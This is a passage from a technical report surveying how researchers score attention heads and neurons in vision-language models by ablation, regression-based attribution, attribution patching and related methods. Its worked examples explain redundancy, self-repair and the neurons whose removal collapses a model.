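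This kind of cancellation also happens in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven language-model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed that output, the next layer sometimes restored some of the missing content. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, where Rushing and Nanda did find self-repair, so the pattern cannot fully explain self-repair.

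In all these cases, something downstream responds to the ablation. A low score can also come from redundancy that existed before the ablation, without any such response. These two causes are easy to confuse, as a hypothetical example with heads A and B shows.

| | Reaction | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | A adds 3 to the margin and B adds 0 | A and B each send 3 to a neuron that passes on at most 3 |
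| Loss when A is ablated | 1 | 0 |
| Loss when both are ablated | 3 | 3 |
| B's output after A is ablated | rises from 0 to 2 | stays at 3 |

Ablating both heads shows that the pair matters but does not distinguish the two cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare B's output before and after ablating A, much as McGrath and colleagues did with layers. If B reacts to the ablation, the low score understates A's role. If the heads are redundant, the model can do without A, but B also scores zero, so a ranking of single heads would miss the mechanism entirely.

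The metric can also make a head look redundant. Suppose ablating a head lowers the right answer's logit margin by 2 on a yes-or-no question. If the margin falls from 6 to 4, the answer's probability drops by less than 2 percentage points, but if it falls from 1 to −1, the probability drops by 46. V-SEAM's scores are changes in probability, so they give most weight to questions on which the model was unsure.

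Rushing and Nanda think the most important heads usually remain recognisable, because self-repair is incomplete and a few heads matter far more than the rest. They worry more about borderline heads, since the amount of repair varies between heads. These studies used text-only models, but many VLM decoders began as text-only models and probably behave similarly. When ablating single heads in LLaVA revealed little, Kim and colleagues suspected self-repair and turned to ablating many heads at once.

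### Attention and probes as substitutes

Causal scores need many passes, so researchers often use substitutes that take less compute. One is the share of a head's attention that goes to the image, which a single pass gives for every head. Gradients can also approximate ablation scores, and they matter more for neurons, which far outnumber heads.

Attention weights don't measure what a head moves. A head that puts 90% of its attention on image tokens with value vectors of length 0.1 moves a vector of length at most 0.09 from them, while one that puts 5% on tokens with value vectors of length 10 can move one of length up to 0.5. The head might also move the same vector whatever the picture shows, or later layers might not use what it adds. Kim and colleagues found that a head's contribution does not necessarily follow its attention to the image.

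Where the attention falls within the image may be more informative. On questions about animals, V-SEAM's positive heads in LLaVA put 84% of their attention inside the box around the object, compared with 7% for its negative heads. But *Where To Look?* (2026) reports that the image tokens with the strongest effect on a VLM's answer often lie away from the relevant object, so a head that attends to the background could still be useful.

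The other common substitute is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's activations. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, trained probes on the residual stream of Qwen2.5-VL-7B for three kinds of spatial question, where chance accuracy is 50%. They then tested the model itself with the real picture and with a grey rectangle in its place.

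| Question | Probe accuracy | Model with picture | Model with grey rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 85% | 82% | 49% |
| Above or below | 94% | 59% | 60% |
| Front or back | 77% | 31% | 45% |

The probe did best on above-or-below questions, where replacing the picture with a grey rectangle made no difference to the model's accuracy. Liao and colleagues attribute the unchanged accuracy to a habit of answering "above". The wording of the questions probably also helped, because the model averaged 70% with the grey rectangle when both answers were weighted equally, and a fixed habit alone would give 50%. On front-or-back questions, the model did use the picture, but doing so made it less accurate than guessing.

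A probe can pick up any information in an activation, including information that later layers never use. It can also miss heads that matter. For example, a head that identifies which object the question is about may be essential for answering "left" or "right", even though a probe can't decode either answer from its output.

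## Scoring heads together by regression

Ablating one head at a time misses any head that has a substitute. The alternative is to ablate many randomly chosen heads at once, repeat this thousands of times with different choices, and use regression to estimate each head's contribution.

### Component attribution

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, set out the general method and call it component attribution. It works on one input at a time. For a given image, let $x_i$ be 1 if component $i$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated, and let $f(x)$ be the model's output with that pattern of ablations. The aim is to find numbers $b$ and $\theta_i$ that make this approximation as accurate as possible:

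$$f(x)\approx b+\sum_i \theta_i x_i$$

Their procedure, COAR (component attribution via regression), has four steps:

1. Pick a random subset containing a fixed share of the components, such as 5%.
2. Ablate the subset, run the model on the image and record the output.
3. Repeat this many times with new random subsets.
4. Fit the equation by linear regression. The coefficient $\theta_i$ is component $i$'s importance score for this image.

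For classifiers, the output is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class.

Shah and colleagues ran COAR by setting a component's weights to zero, rather than by mean ablation. A component is a convolutional filter or one row of a weight matrix. They acknowledge that zeroing also moves later activations away from their usual values, so the scores include the effect of that shift. In a small image classifier, halving the activations instead of zeroing them gave similar scores. The regression works with any replacement value, including the mean.

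Components interact, so a sum of fixed contributions may not fit. Shah and colleagues tested the fit by predicting the effect of ablating new random subsets of components. They compared COAR with ablating each component alone and adding up the effects. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual outputs for three image classifiers.

| Model | Components | Share ablated | Runs per image | COAR | Adding up single ablations |
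|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

COAR is clearly better, though a correlation of 0.76 still leaves about 42% of the variance unexplained. Its predictions also get worse when the share of components ablated in the test differs from the share used for fitting. For ViT-B/16, the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.58 when the test ablated 10% instead of 5%. When Shah and colleagues fitted ResNet-50 at 10%, the scores predicted the effects of large ablations better and those of small ones worse. So a coefficient describes what a component adds when a certain share of the others is missing, rather than a fixed property of the component.

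### Finding the parts of CLIP that read text

Shah and colleagues applied COAR to CLIP to study typographic attacks, in which a word added to a scene causes the model to classify the picture by that word. For example, the model can classify a picture of a household object as a taxi if "taxi" is written across it. They treated each of the 82,944 weight rows in the attention and MLP blocks of a ViT-B/16 encoder as a component. When they ablated 3% of the components, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to 0.7.

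They then looked for rows that hurt the model only when text is present. For each row, they took its coefficients on a few images with added text ($T$) and on the same images without it ($R$), and computed a standard two-sample statistic:

$$\tau_i=\frac{\bar\theta_i(T)-\bar\theta_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/n_T+\sigma_i^2(R)/n_R}}$$

A strongly negative value means the row lowers the right answer's margin much more when the picture contains text. They set the 300 rows with the most negative values to zero, about 0.4% of the total.

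| Accuracy on held-out images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Text added digitally | 51% | 89% |
| Real text in the scene | 54% | 86% |
| No added text | 95% | about the same |

The search used only digitally added text and 15 to 25 images (the paper gives both figures). The improvement carried over to real text, which suggests that the rows respond to written words in general and not to an artefact of the pasting.

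This is good evidence that the attack depends on a small share of CLIP's weight rows, but the number of rows does not determine the number of heads. Each head in this encoder has 192 rows for its queries, keys and values, so 300 rows could make up fewer than two heads or be spread across every head in the model.

### Head attribution in ten generative models

Kim and colleagues adapted the method to the attention heads of generative VLMs and called their version head attribution. They studied ten models: LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT in two sizes each, InternVL2.5 in four sizes, and Qwen2-VL in two. For the main experiments on naming objects, they used 200 COCO images, each with one main object that the model named correctly in a single word.

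They first ablated heads one at a time, blocking each head's image-to-text flow with averaged keys and values. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. On spatial questions, by contrast, patching one head in Gemma3-4B can restore the whole answer. A small set of heads could still be responsible in LLaVA. If the effects added up, 20 heads at 5% each would account for the whole difference, and that is only about 2% of LLaVA's 1,024 heads.

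Next, they ran the model 10,000 times on each image, ablating a random 75% of the heads each time, and recorded the normalised score for the right word. They fitted an elastic net to 80% of the runs. This is a linear regression whose penalty shrinks the coefficients and sets many weak ones to zero. They used the other 20% to check its predictions.

The linear model predicted the held-out runs well. The average share of variance it explained ($R^2$) ranged from 0.77 in InternVL2.5-8B to 0.92 in InternVL2.5-1B, and was 0.82 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The fits are better than COAR's, possibly because a model has far fewer heads than weight rows and because the language model keeps working no matter how many heads lose access to the image.

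For LLaVA-1.5-7B, one image takes about 0.81 GPU hours, or roughly 160 GPU hours for all 200 images. Single-head ablation needs about a tenth as many runs.

### Does the ranking find smaller sets?

A good fit does not guarantee that the top-ranked heads can perform the task, so Kim and colleagues started from a fully ablated model and turned heads on one at a time in order of their coefficients. They counted how many heads it took to bring the sufficiency score above 0.8, and how many they had to ablate in an intact model to bring the necessity score below 0.2. They repeated this with three other rankings: a random order, the share of attention on the image, and the effect of ablating each head alone.

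Head attribution needed the fewest heads on both tests. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this held at every sufficiency threshold tested from 0.5 to 0.9 and every necessity threshold tested from 0.5 to 0.1. The tests use the same kind of ablation as the fitting, which somewhat favours the regression, but single-head ablation has the same advantage and still did worse.

These counts are for one image at a time, since each image has its own coefficients and therefore its own ranking and smallest set. Kim and colleagues counted how often each head belonged to the set that reached 0.8, and found that some heads appeared for many images and others for only a few. A single set that works for all 200 images would have to include many of the less common heads, so it could be much larger than the set for a typical image.

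### Two heads that depend on each other

The following example, devised for this report, shows what the regression measures when heads interact and why the share of heads ablated matters. Suppose a behaviour depends on two heads, A and B, and the output is 1 if the behaviour works and 0 if it fails. In one version either head is enough, and in the other both are necessary.

Let each head stay intact with probability $q$, independently of the other. The regression coefficient for A is then the average output with A intact minus the average output with A ablated:

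$$\theta_A=\mathbb{E}[f\mid x_A=1]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid x_A=0]$$

If either head is enough, the output is always 1 with A intact. With A ablated, it is 1 only when B is intact, which happens with probability $q$, so A's coefficient is $1-q$. If the model needs both heads, the output is 1 with probability $q$ when A is intact and always 0 when A is ablated, so A's coefficient is $q$. B's coefficient is the same as A's in each case.

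| Score for head A | Only A ablated | 12.5% ablated | 50% ablated | 75% ablated | 87.5% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

(Ablating exactly 75% of several hundred heads, as Kim and colleagues did, gives almost the same result as ablating each with probability 0.75.)

Ablating 75% of the heads raises head A's score from 0 to 0.75 if A and B are interchangeable, because B is usually missing and restoring A then has its full effect. If the model needs both heads together, A's score falls from 1 to 0.25, because restoring A has no effect when B is missing.

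What a head's score measures therefore depends on the share of heads ablated. When the share is very low, the score measures what the model loses without that head, as in single-head ablation, whereas a very high share measures what the head can do almost alone, which is closer to testing whether it is sufficient.

### Why heavy ablation worked better

Kim and colleagues varied the share of heads ablated from 12.5% to 87.5% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Both tests took fewer heads when the rankings came from shares above 50%, and the exact share above 50% made little difference. They attribute this to weaker interactions between heads when many are ablated at once. In the two-head example, though, the interaction remains under heavy ablation, which reveals heads that can replace each other and partly hides heads that depend on each other. If the same happens in LLaVA, the advantage of heavy ablation suggests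 that redundancy is the more common kind of interaction for this task.

The sufficiency test keeps only a few heads, so a simpler explanation is that a ranking fitted with most heads missing suits it better, just as COAR's scores predict best when the share of components ablated is close to the share used for fitting. The necessity test leaves most heads intact, so redundancy explains its result instead. The necessity score cannot fall until the researcher has also ablated all the substitutes, and a ranking that gives substitutes low scores reaches them late.

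The kind of ablation probably matters too. If a behaviour needs $k$ heads together, each head's coefficient is $q^{k-1}$, which is only 0.004 for five heads at $q=0.25$. If the five heads are interchangeable, it is $(1-q)^{k-1}$, or 0.32. Heavy ablation could therefore miss a chain of heads that pass the same information along. Kim and colleagues avoid most of this problem because their ablation leaves the steps between words intact. For a method that ablates whole heads, ablating 75% of them could be a poor choice.

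Shah and colleagues ablated 5 to 10% of the components because they worried that an image classifier with too many missing would no longer resemble the original. In ResNet models, ablating 15% already lowered accuracy a great deal. Comparing the rankings from several ablation shares would be a sensible check in any new setting. If a component's score rises as the share grows, other components can probably do the same job, whereas a falling score probably means that the component depends on others to have its effect.

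### What the linear model hides

In the two-head example at $q=0.25$, the best linear fit when either head is enough is

$$\hat f(x)=0.0625+0.75\,x_A+0.75\,x_B$$

The regression explains 86% of the variance, even though the two heads are completely redundant. But it predicts 1.56 instead of 1 for the intact model, and a drop of 0.75 from ablating A alone, when the true drop is zero. The fit is good because the regression is most wrong when both heads are intact, which happens in only one run in sixteen.

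An $R^2$ of 0.8 at 75% ablation is therefore no evidence that heads contribute independently or that the equation describes the intact model. The held-out runs do not test this, because they also have 75% of the heads ablated.

The same problem makes individual coefficients hard to interpret. Two heads with coefficients of 0.25 might each contribute a quarter of the output regardless of what else is intact, or they might contribute nothing alone and produce the whole output together. The linear equations for the two cases differ only in the constant.

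The sufficiency and necessity tests show some of what the equation leaves out. Kim and colleagues found that it took substantially more heads to bring the necessity score below 0.2 than to bring the sufficiency score above 0.8. If contributions simply added up, a set with a sufficiency score of 0.8 would have a necessity score of exactly 0.2. The need for extra heads means that the remaining heads can still produce more than a fifth of the effect even when a sufficient set is ablated. Kim and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, which fits the two-head example.

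The gap is unlikely to come mainly from fitting the ranking under heavy ablation and then using it to choose heads for a test that leaves most heads intact, because rankings fitted under light ablation needed even more heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. This mismatch might still explain part of the gap.

The gap also grew with model size, and Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models have more redundant heads. This is plausible, but they count heads rather than shares of the total. Larger models usually have more heads, so the gap could widen even if the redundant share stayed the same.

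To represent interactions directly, the equation needs products of the $x$ values. The output in the two versions of the example is

$$f_{\text{either}}=x_A+x_B-x_Ax_B,\qquad f_{\text{both}}=x_Ax_B$$

A negative product term means the two heads are redundant, contributing less together than the sum of their separate contributions, while a positive one means they are synergistic and contribute more. LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs, far too many product terms to estimate from 10,000 runs without further assumptions.

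*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) relies on two patterns: only a few interactions matter much, and when a large group of features interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups usually do too. The method fits gradient-boosted trees, a model made of many small decision trees, to the outputs from random ablations, because trees are good at finding these nested interactions. It then extracts the most important terms from the trees.

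Most of their tests removed parts of the input instead of parts of the model. In one, they masked image patches and caption words for a CLIP model. A linear fit stopped improving as they added more runs, while the tree-based fit kept improving. They also tested the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text-only model, on multiple-choice questions. Taking interactions into account let them remove more heads than a linear ranking did. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in deeper layers.

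The same approach should work on a VLM's heads, but it would take more runs than head attribution. Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ runs for $n$ input features. For 1,024 heads, that is about 20,000 to 82,000 runs per image, or two to eight times as many.

### Which heads matter, and for what

In most of the ten models, the important heads are in the middle and later layers. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT have similar distributions of important heads and use the same underlying language model, so Kim and colleagues suspect that the language model partly determines which heads are important.

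They found no significant correlation between a head's coefficient and its attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, many early heads attend strongly to the image but contribute little. This is a serious problem for studies that rank heads by attention, though the measure they tested is crude because it averages a head's attention over all the text tokens, and their later experiment indicates that most of those tokens receive little useful image information.

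In that experiment, they kept only the heads needed for a sufficiency score of 0.8 and blocked the image's flow to one text token at a time. The important tokens were mostly the final colon and parts of the word "ASSISTANT", which marks the start of the model's reply. The words of the question hardly mattered. Letting image information reach only the important tokens preserved 98% of the remaining score in LLaVA-1.5-7B and between 82% and 99% across the ten models. A head that reads the image only at the final colon would have low average attention but could still be essential, so attention measured at the important tokens might predict importance better.

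Kim and colleagues also applied the regression to image tokens in the LLaVA models, ablating 75% of them at a time. Only some of the tokens covering the object contributed, along with a few in the background. Attention was more informative here. Attention weighted by the importance of each head and text token had a correlation of 0.70 with the image tokens' coefficients in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The head coefficients were stable when the prompt's wording changed. The researchers had ChatGPT write nine other prompts for the same task, such as "In one word, what is the primary focus of the photo?", and collected 40 samples for each. The average cosine similarity with the original coefficients ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. A few heads with large coefficients for every image would raise this average, so it would be easier to interpret alongside the similarity between coefficients for pictures of unrelated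 objects.

The coefficients depend more on what a picture shows than on how it looks. Pictures of the same kind of object tend to have similar coefficients even when the object's size and position vary, and pictures of related objects usually cluster together. The patterns also held across 300 photographs, sketches and clip-art images.

To see what individual heads contribute, Kim and colleagues projected their outputs onto the vocabulary and listed the highest-scoring words for each. For a picture of a dog, the words from one of the top heads included "dog", "fetch" and "water". For a doughnut, the words from the same head included "Baker" and "bread", so it seems to carry information about many kinds of object. Other top heads produced words with no clear connection to the picture, and their coefficients alone do not explain their function.

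## Scoring neurons

A generative VLM has too many neurons to ablate one at a time. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 352,256, so scoring them all on a single question would take that many reruns. Scoring each neuron separately at each of about 600 token positions would take about 210 million. Researchers therefore approximate the scores of all neurons at once. One method uses gradients, and another, HONES, measures how much each neuron's direct contribution to the answer depends on important heads.

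### Attribution patching with integrated gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation without actually replacing it. It starts, like activation patching, from two inputs: the original prompt and a counterfactual prompt with a different answer. Let $a_u$ be component $u$'s activation on the original and $a'_u$ its activation on the counterfactual. If the logit difference changed in a straight line between the two values, the effect of the replacement would be

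$$\Delta\mathrm{LD}\approx(a'_u-a_u)\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial a_u}$$

One backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust weights, gives this gradient for every activation in the model. Scoring all neurons at all positions therefore takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to neurons in text-only models, points out that a neuron scores high only if its activation differs greatly between the two inputs and the output is highly sensitive to that activation.

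The straight-line assumption often fails. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on the original and 0 on the counterfactual. The logit difference is 4 whenever the activation is at least 1, and it falls linearly to 0 as the activation drops from 1 to 0. Setting the activation to 0 would lower the logit difference by 4, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the neuron's score is also zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by averaging the gradient over several inputs between the two prompts. The procedure has four steps:

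1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and record all activations.
2. Blend the two prompts' input embeddings, $e$ and $e'$, in $k$ equal steps from the counterfactual to the original.
3. Run the model forwards and backwards on each blend and record the gradients. The last blend is the original prompt itself, so this run also gives the original activations.
4. Average the gradients and multiply by the difference in activation.

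With $k=5$, this takes six forward and five backward passes. The version that Nikankin and colleagues use for VLMs also takes the absolute value:

$$E(u)=\left|(a'_u-a_u)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left.\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial a_u}\right|_{\,e'+\frac{i}{k}(e-e')}\right|$$

If the activation in the example moves in proportion to the blend, it takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients at these values are 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.6. The score is then $2\times1.6=3.2$, much closer to the true effect of 4.

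Averaging also makes redundant components easier to find. In the earlier example of two heads, the plain gradient gives head A the same score as ablating it alone, which is 0 if either head is enough and 1 if the model needs both. If both heads' signals fade in proportion to the blend, averaging over five blends changes these scores to 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. Both are close to the 0.5 that regression gives when half the heads are missing, because each blend weakens the other head along with head A.

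The approximation is useful but rough. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the plain version with real patching for connections between components in a language model. The scores explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. Hanna and colleagues found that, on six tasks in GPT-2 small, scores computed with integrated gradients had correlations above 0.8 with the real effects, higher than the plain version's on every task. But on the Mary-and-John task, sets chosen by either version levelled off at a sufficiency of about 0.6, while sets chosen by real patching passed 0.8.

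The evidence is weaker for images. A blend of two photographs' visual tokens does not correspond to any photograph, so some of the gradients come from inputs unlike anything in training.

To approximate mean ablation instead, a researcher can replace $a'_u$ in the plain formula with the component's mean. The integrated-gradients version is harder to adapt because it needs a matching second input, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes. Hanna and colleagues mention a slower variant that blends activations instead of inputs, which could run from an activation to its mean.

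### The same tasks with images and with text

Nikankin and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They wrote five tasks, each with an image version and a text version:

- counting objects of one kind
- solving an arithmetic problem
- naming the colour of an object from its place in a row
- recalling a fact about a person or landmark
- judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral

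For counting, for example, the model gets either a picture of the objects or a list of their names, followed by the same question.

Nikankin and colleagues treated each head or neuron at each token position as a separate component. They scored the components on 75% of the prompts and tested sets of the highest-scoring ones on the rest. To test a set, they gave every component outside it its counterfactual value. They defined the circuit for each task as the smallest set that passed their 80% sufficiency threshold.

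The circuits contain an average of 7% of components for text and 15% for images, according to the paper's summary, but the sizes it lists for each model and task average about 5% and 13%. These sizes range from 1% for text arithmetic in Qwen to 20% for most of Pixtral's image tasks. All eight circuits above 10% are listed at exactly 20%, and four of them have sufficiency scores of about 90% or more. This suggests the search used coarse steps at larger sizes, so smaller circuits might also have passed.

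These percentages count each neuron separately at each position, so they don't show how many different neurons a task uses. A 15% circuit could contain every neuron at 15% of the positions, or 15% of the neurons at every position. Nikankin and colleagues attribute the larger image circuits to the larger number of image tokens. But those tokens also increase the total number of components, so the explanation holds only if the circuits include a larger share of the components at image positions than at text positions.

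The 80% threshold also has a different meaning here than it would with mean ablation. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the original prompt. Replacing everything with values from the counterfactual makes the model favour the other answer, so the fully ablated score might be −4, and a sufficiency of 80% then corresponds to a logit difference of 2.4. With means and equally common answers, the fully ablated score would be near 0, and 80% would correspond to 3.2. The lower logit difference makes the counterfactual test easier to pass, but the replaced components push towards the wrong answer, which makes it harder. The circuit sizes are therefore not estimates of what mean ablation would find.

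Nikankin and colleagues then measured how much the two circuits for each task overlap. They divided the number of components the circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of the two circuits. They did this separately for heads and neurons, averaged the two results, and rescaled the result so that random sets of the same sizes score 0% and identical sets score 100%.

| Token positions | Average overlap |
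|---|---|
| The image or the text describing it | close to 0 |
| The question | 12% |
| The last token, where the answer begins | 38% |
| Overall | 18% |

An overlap of 18% is less extreme than it sounds. If two circuits of equal size have this overlap, each shares about 31% of its components with the other, ignoring the correction for chance. Unequal sizes also lower the maximum possible overlap. If a text circuit with 7% of components lay entirely inside an image circuit with 15%, the overlap would be only 47%.

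The circuits for the image and text versions overlap little, but their different neurons and heads can do the same job at the question and answer positions. A set that passes the sufficiency test may therefore be one of several that would. Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts of the circuits between the two versions and measured sufficiency again. Swapping the components at the question positions, or those at the last token, made little difference. Swapping the components that process the image or its description lowered sufficiency to the level of random components.

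### HONES

HONES is a method for finding neurons that depend on important heads. Wang, Hu and Jiang first score every head with the sibling-head mean. They keep the top 30 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and the top 25 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, since removing more heads than that did little further damage.

Next, they compute how strongly each neuron pushes towards the right answer $y$ at the last token of the prompt. They call this the neuron's write-in contribution:

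$$c_i(x,y)=z_i\,W_{\text{down}}[i,:]\cdot u_y$$

As before, $z_i$ is the activation and $W_{\text{down}}[i,:]$ is the fixed vector it multiplies. The vector $u_y$ is the answer's direction in the model's output matrix, averaged over tokens if the answer has several. For captions, rare words get more weight than common ones.

Finally, they replace each important head in turn, recompute all the contributions, and average the drops:

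$$I_i=\sum_{h}w_h\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max\big(0,\;c_i(x,y)-c_i^{\setminus h}(x,y)\big)\Big],\qquad w_h=\frac{S(h)}{\sum_{h'}S(h')}$$

Here $c_i^{\setminus h}$ is the contribution with head $h$ replaced, and $S(h)$ is the head's importance score. Suppose a neuron contributes 0.5 on one input, 0.1 with one head replaced, and 0.6 with another head replaced instead. If the heads have weights 0.7 and 0.3, the neuron's score on this input is $0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0=0.28$.

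Once the heads are known, scoring every neuron in LLaVA takes only 31 runs per input. Wang, Hu and Jiang report 8.3 seconds per question, compared with 46.5 for a gradient-based method and 82.4 for patching neurons in groups. The 8.3 seconds probably excludes the search for heads, which takes over a thousand reruns per question.

Neurons in layers before all the important heads score zero however much they matter, because replacing a head cannot change anything computed before it. This may partly explain why the top neurons are mostly in the middle and late layers. The score also covers only direct effects at the last token, so it misses neurons that process image tokens for later heads to use. Because negative changes count as zero, random fluctuations do not cancel. For example, a neuron whose contribution falls by 1 half the time and rises by 1 the other half still scores 0.5.

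#### How much the top neurons matter

For the main test, Wang, Hu and Jiang used 12,000 COCO photographs, each with four tasks: answering a question, reading text, writing a caption and choosing a matching caption (retrieval). They scored neurons on 7,000 photographs, then masked the top 1%, about 3,500 in LLaVA, by suppressing their activations rather than replacing them with means. They measured the effect on performance on another 3,000 photographs. The table gives the relative drop.

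| Ranking of neurons | LLaVA: questions | LLaVA: all four tasks | Qwen: questions | Qwen: all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HONES | 27.3% | 18.4% | 36.5% | 21.9% |
| Gradient-based (QRNCA) | 20.8% | not tested | 24.5% | not tested |
| Patching in groups | 18.0% | not tested | 20.1% | not tested |
| Direct effect on the answer | 7.4% | not tested | 9.8% | not tested |
| Mean size of activation | 6.8% | 8.9% | 22.1% | 12.0% |
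| HONES with random heads | 9.7% | 6.9% | 13.0% | 11.6% |
| HONES without heads | 10.2% | 5.3% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Random neurons | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

HONES finds neurons that matter more than random ones, and using the right heads accounts for much of its advantage. Removing the top 1% of neurons lowered LLaVA's accuracy on the questions from 65.2% to 47.4%, so the model still answered many of them correctly. The test does not measure whether those neurons are sufficient on their own.

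The comparison with other methods is less certain. For reading text, three of the activation-based rankings have exactly the same drops in both models, which probably reflects an error and makes their four-task averages unreliable. Wang, Hu and Jiang also did not test attribution patching with integrated gradients, the most obvious alternative.

They then tried to improve the models by rescaling important neurons, replacing $z_i$ with $\lambda_i z_i$ and leaving all weights unchanged. They chose these neurons from the subgroup whose removal had hurt the task most, rather than using the whole top 1%. They learned the factors $\lambda_i$ on 2,000 other photographs, penalizing predictions far from the model's original ones.

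| | LLaVA: before | LLaVA: after | Qwen: before | Qwen: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (accuracy) | 65.2% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 69.1% |
| Reading text (string similarity) | 0.576 | 0.602 | 0.658 | 0.679 |
| Captions (BLEU-4) | 0.129 | 0.141 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| Retrieval (NDCG@5) | 0.933 | 0.963 | 0.946 | 0.958 |

The gains are small but consistent. Learning scaling factors for the same number of randomly chosen neurons produced almost no improvement, so the choice of neurons matters. Part of the gain comes from tuning each neuron separately, since doubling all the selected activations raised LLaVA's accuracy on questions by only 0.9 points.

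### Neurons whose removal collapses the model

A much smaller number of neurons can be enough to break a VLM completely. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, a study first released in December 2025, searched LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B for such neurons. They had the models describe 300 photographs from each of ten categories and scored each unit by

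$$\mathcal{I}_u=\mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a_u}\right|^{\alpha}|a_u|\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss. They set $\alpha=1$ for InstructBLIP and $\alpha=0$ for LLaVA, so LLaVA's score is just the average size of the activation.

They masked units in order of score until, on 100 new photographs, perplexity jumped at least tenfold in one step and the CLIP similarity between picture and description fell to the level of random pairs. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to the model.

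| Part of the model masked | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder, MLP gate units | 5 | 1,200 to 10,600 |
| Decoder, MLP output coordinates | 4 | 1,000 to 14,400 |
| Module between encoder and decoder | no collapse | no collapse |
| Image encoder | no collapse | no collapse |

The ranges cover the ten categories. Ablating the same five gate units broke LLaVA in every category. Three of these units are in layer 1 and two are in layer 30 of the decoder, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 31. Perplexity rose from between 2 and 3 to several thousand, and the model produced empty or meaningless output. It also failed on prompts with no image.

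The two rows cover different kinds of decoder unit. Setting a gate unit to zero switches off one neuron, so the first row gives the number of neurons in the usual sense. The second row gives the number of coordinates of the MLP block's output, to which all of the layer's neurons contribute. The four "neurons" in the headline figure are therefore output coordinates, and the corresponding figure for neurons is five.

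When the vision parts were masked, the models still wrote fluent text, but it no longer matched the picture. In LLaVA, this failure required masking 61% to 97% of the projector's units or 17% to 30% of the image encoder's. In InstructBLIP, masking only 30 to 150 of the 9,216 units in the Q-Former, its connecting module, was enough.

Lu and colleagues interpret InstructBLIP's higher counts in the decoder as greater robustness, but the different scoring formulas could also explain them. The count at collapse is the rank of the last neuron that had to be ablated, so it includes every higher-ranked neuron, whether or not it matters. If including the gradient lowered the rank of a few essential neurons, the count could reach 1,200 even though only a handful caused the collapse. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their sets may not be minimal.

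As a control, masking the same number of random neurons several times had negligible effects. But five random neurons out of 352,256 will almost always be unimportant. Masking neurons with similarly large activations, or neurons in the same layers, would be a stronger control.

The fragility probably comes from the language model. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found it in 21 text-only models in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, where setting as few as three units to zero was enough to break a model. They chose the units whose activations changed most when they added noise to the input. In one model with 70 billion parameters, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 74% after they removed the first unit, 46% after the second and almost zero after the third. Ablating one unit at a time could miss this kind of dependence.

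However, size alone does not identify such units in every model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing individual known weights can cripple some language models, but that removing the largest weights from Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B did no harm.

The replacement value could matter a great deal here. Qin and colleagues used zero, and Lu and colleagues do not specify a value but presumably did the same. If a neuron has a large, nearly constant activation, replacing it with zero could break the model while replacing it with the mean could leave the model working, as with head A in the earlier invented example. The mean would have to be computed separately for each token position, because earlier work that Qin and colleagues cite found very large activations that persist at fixed positions.

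### Neurons for every output and neurons for one task

A neuron whose removal breaks every output is necessary for answering questions about images only because it is necessary for producing any text. A large drop on one task is not enough to distinguish it from a neuron that carries information for that task. To tell them apart, a researcher also needs to test other tasks, including ones without images, and compare the effects of setting the neuron's activation to zero and to its mean.

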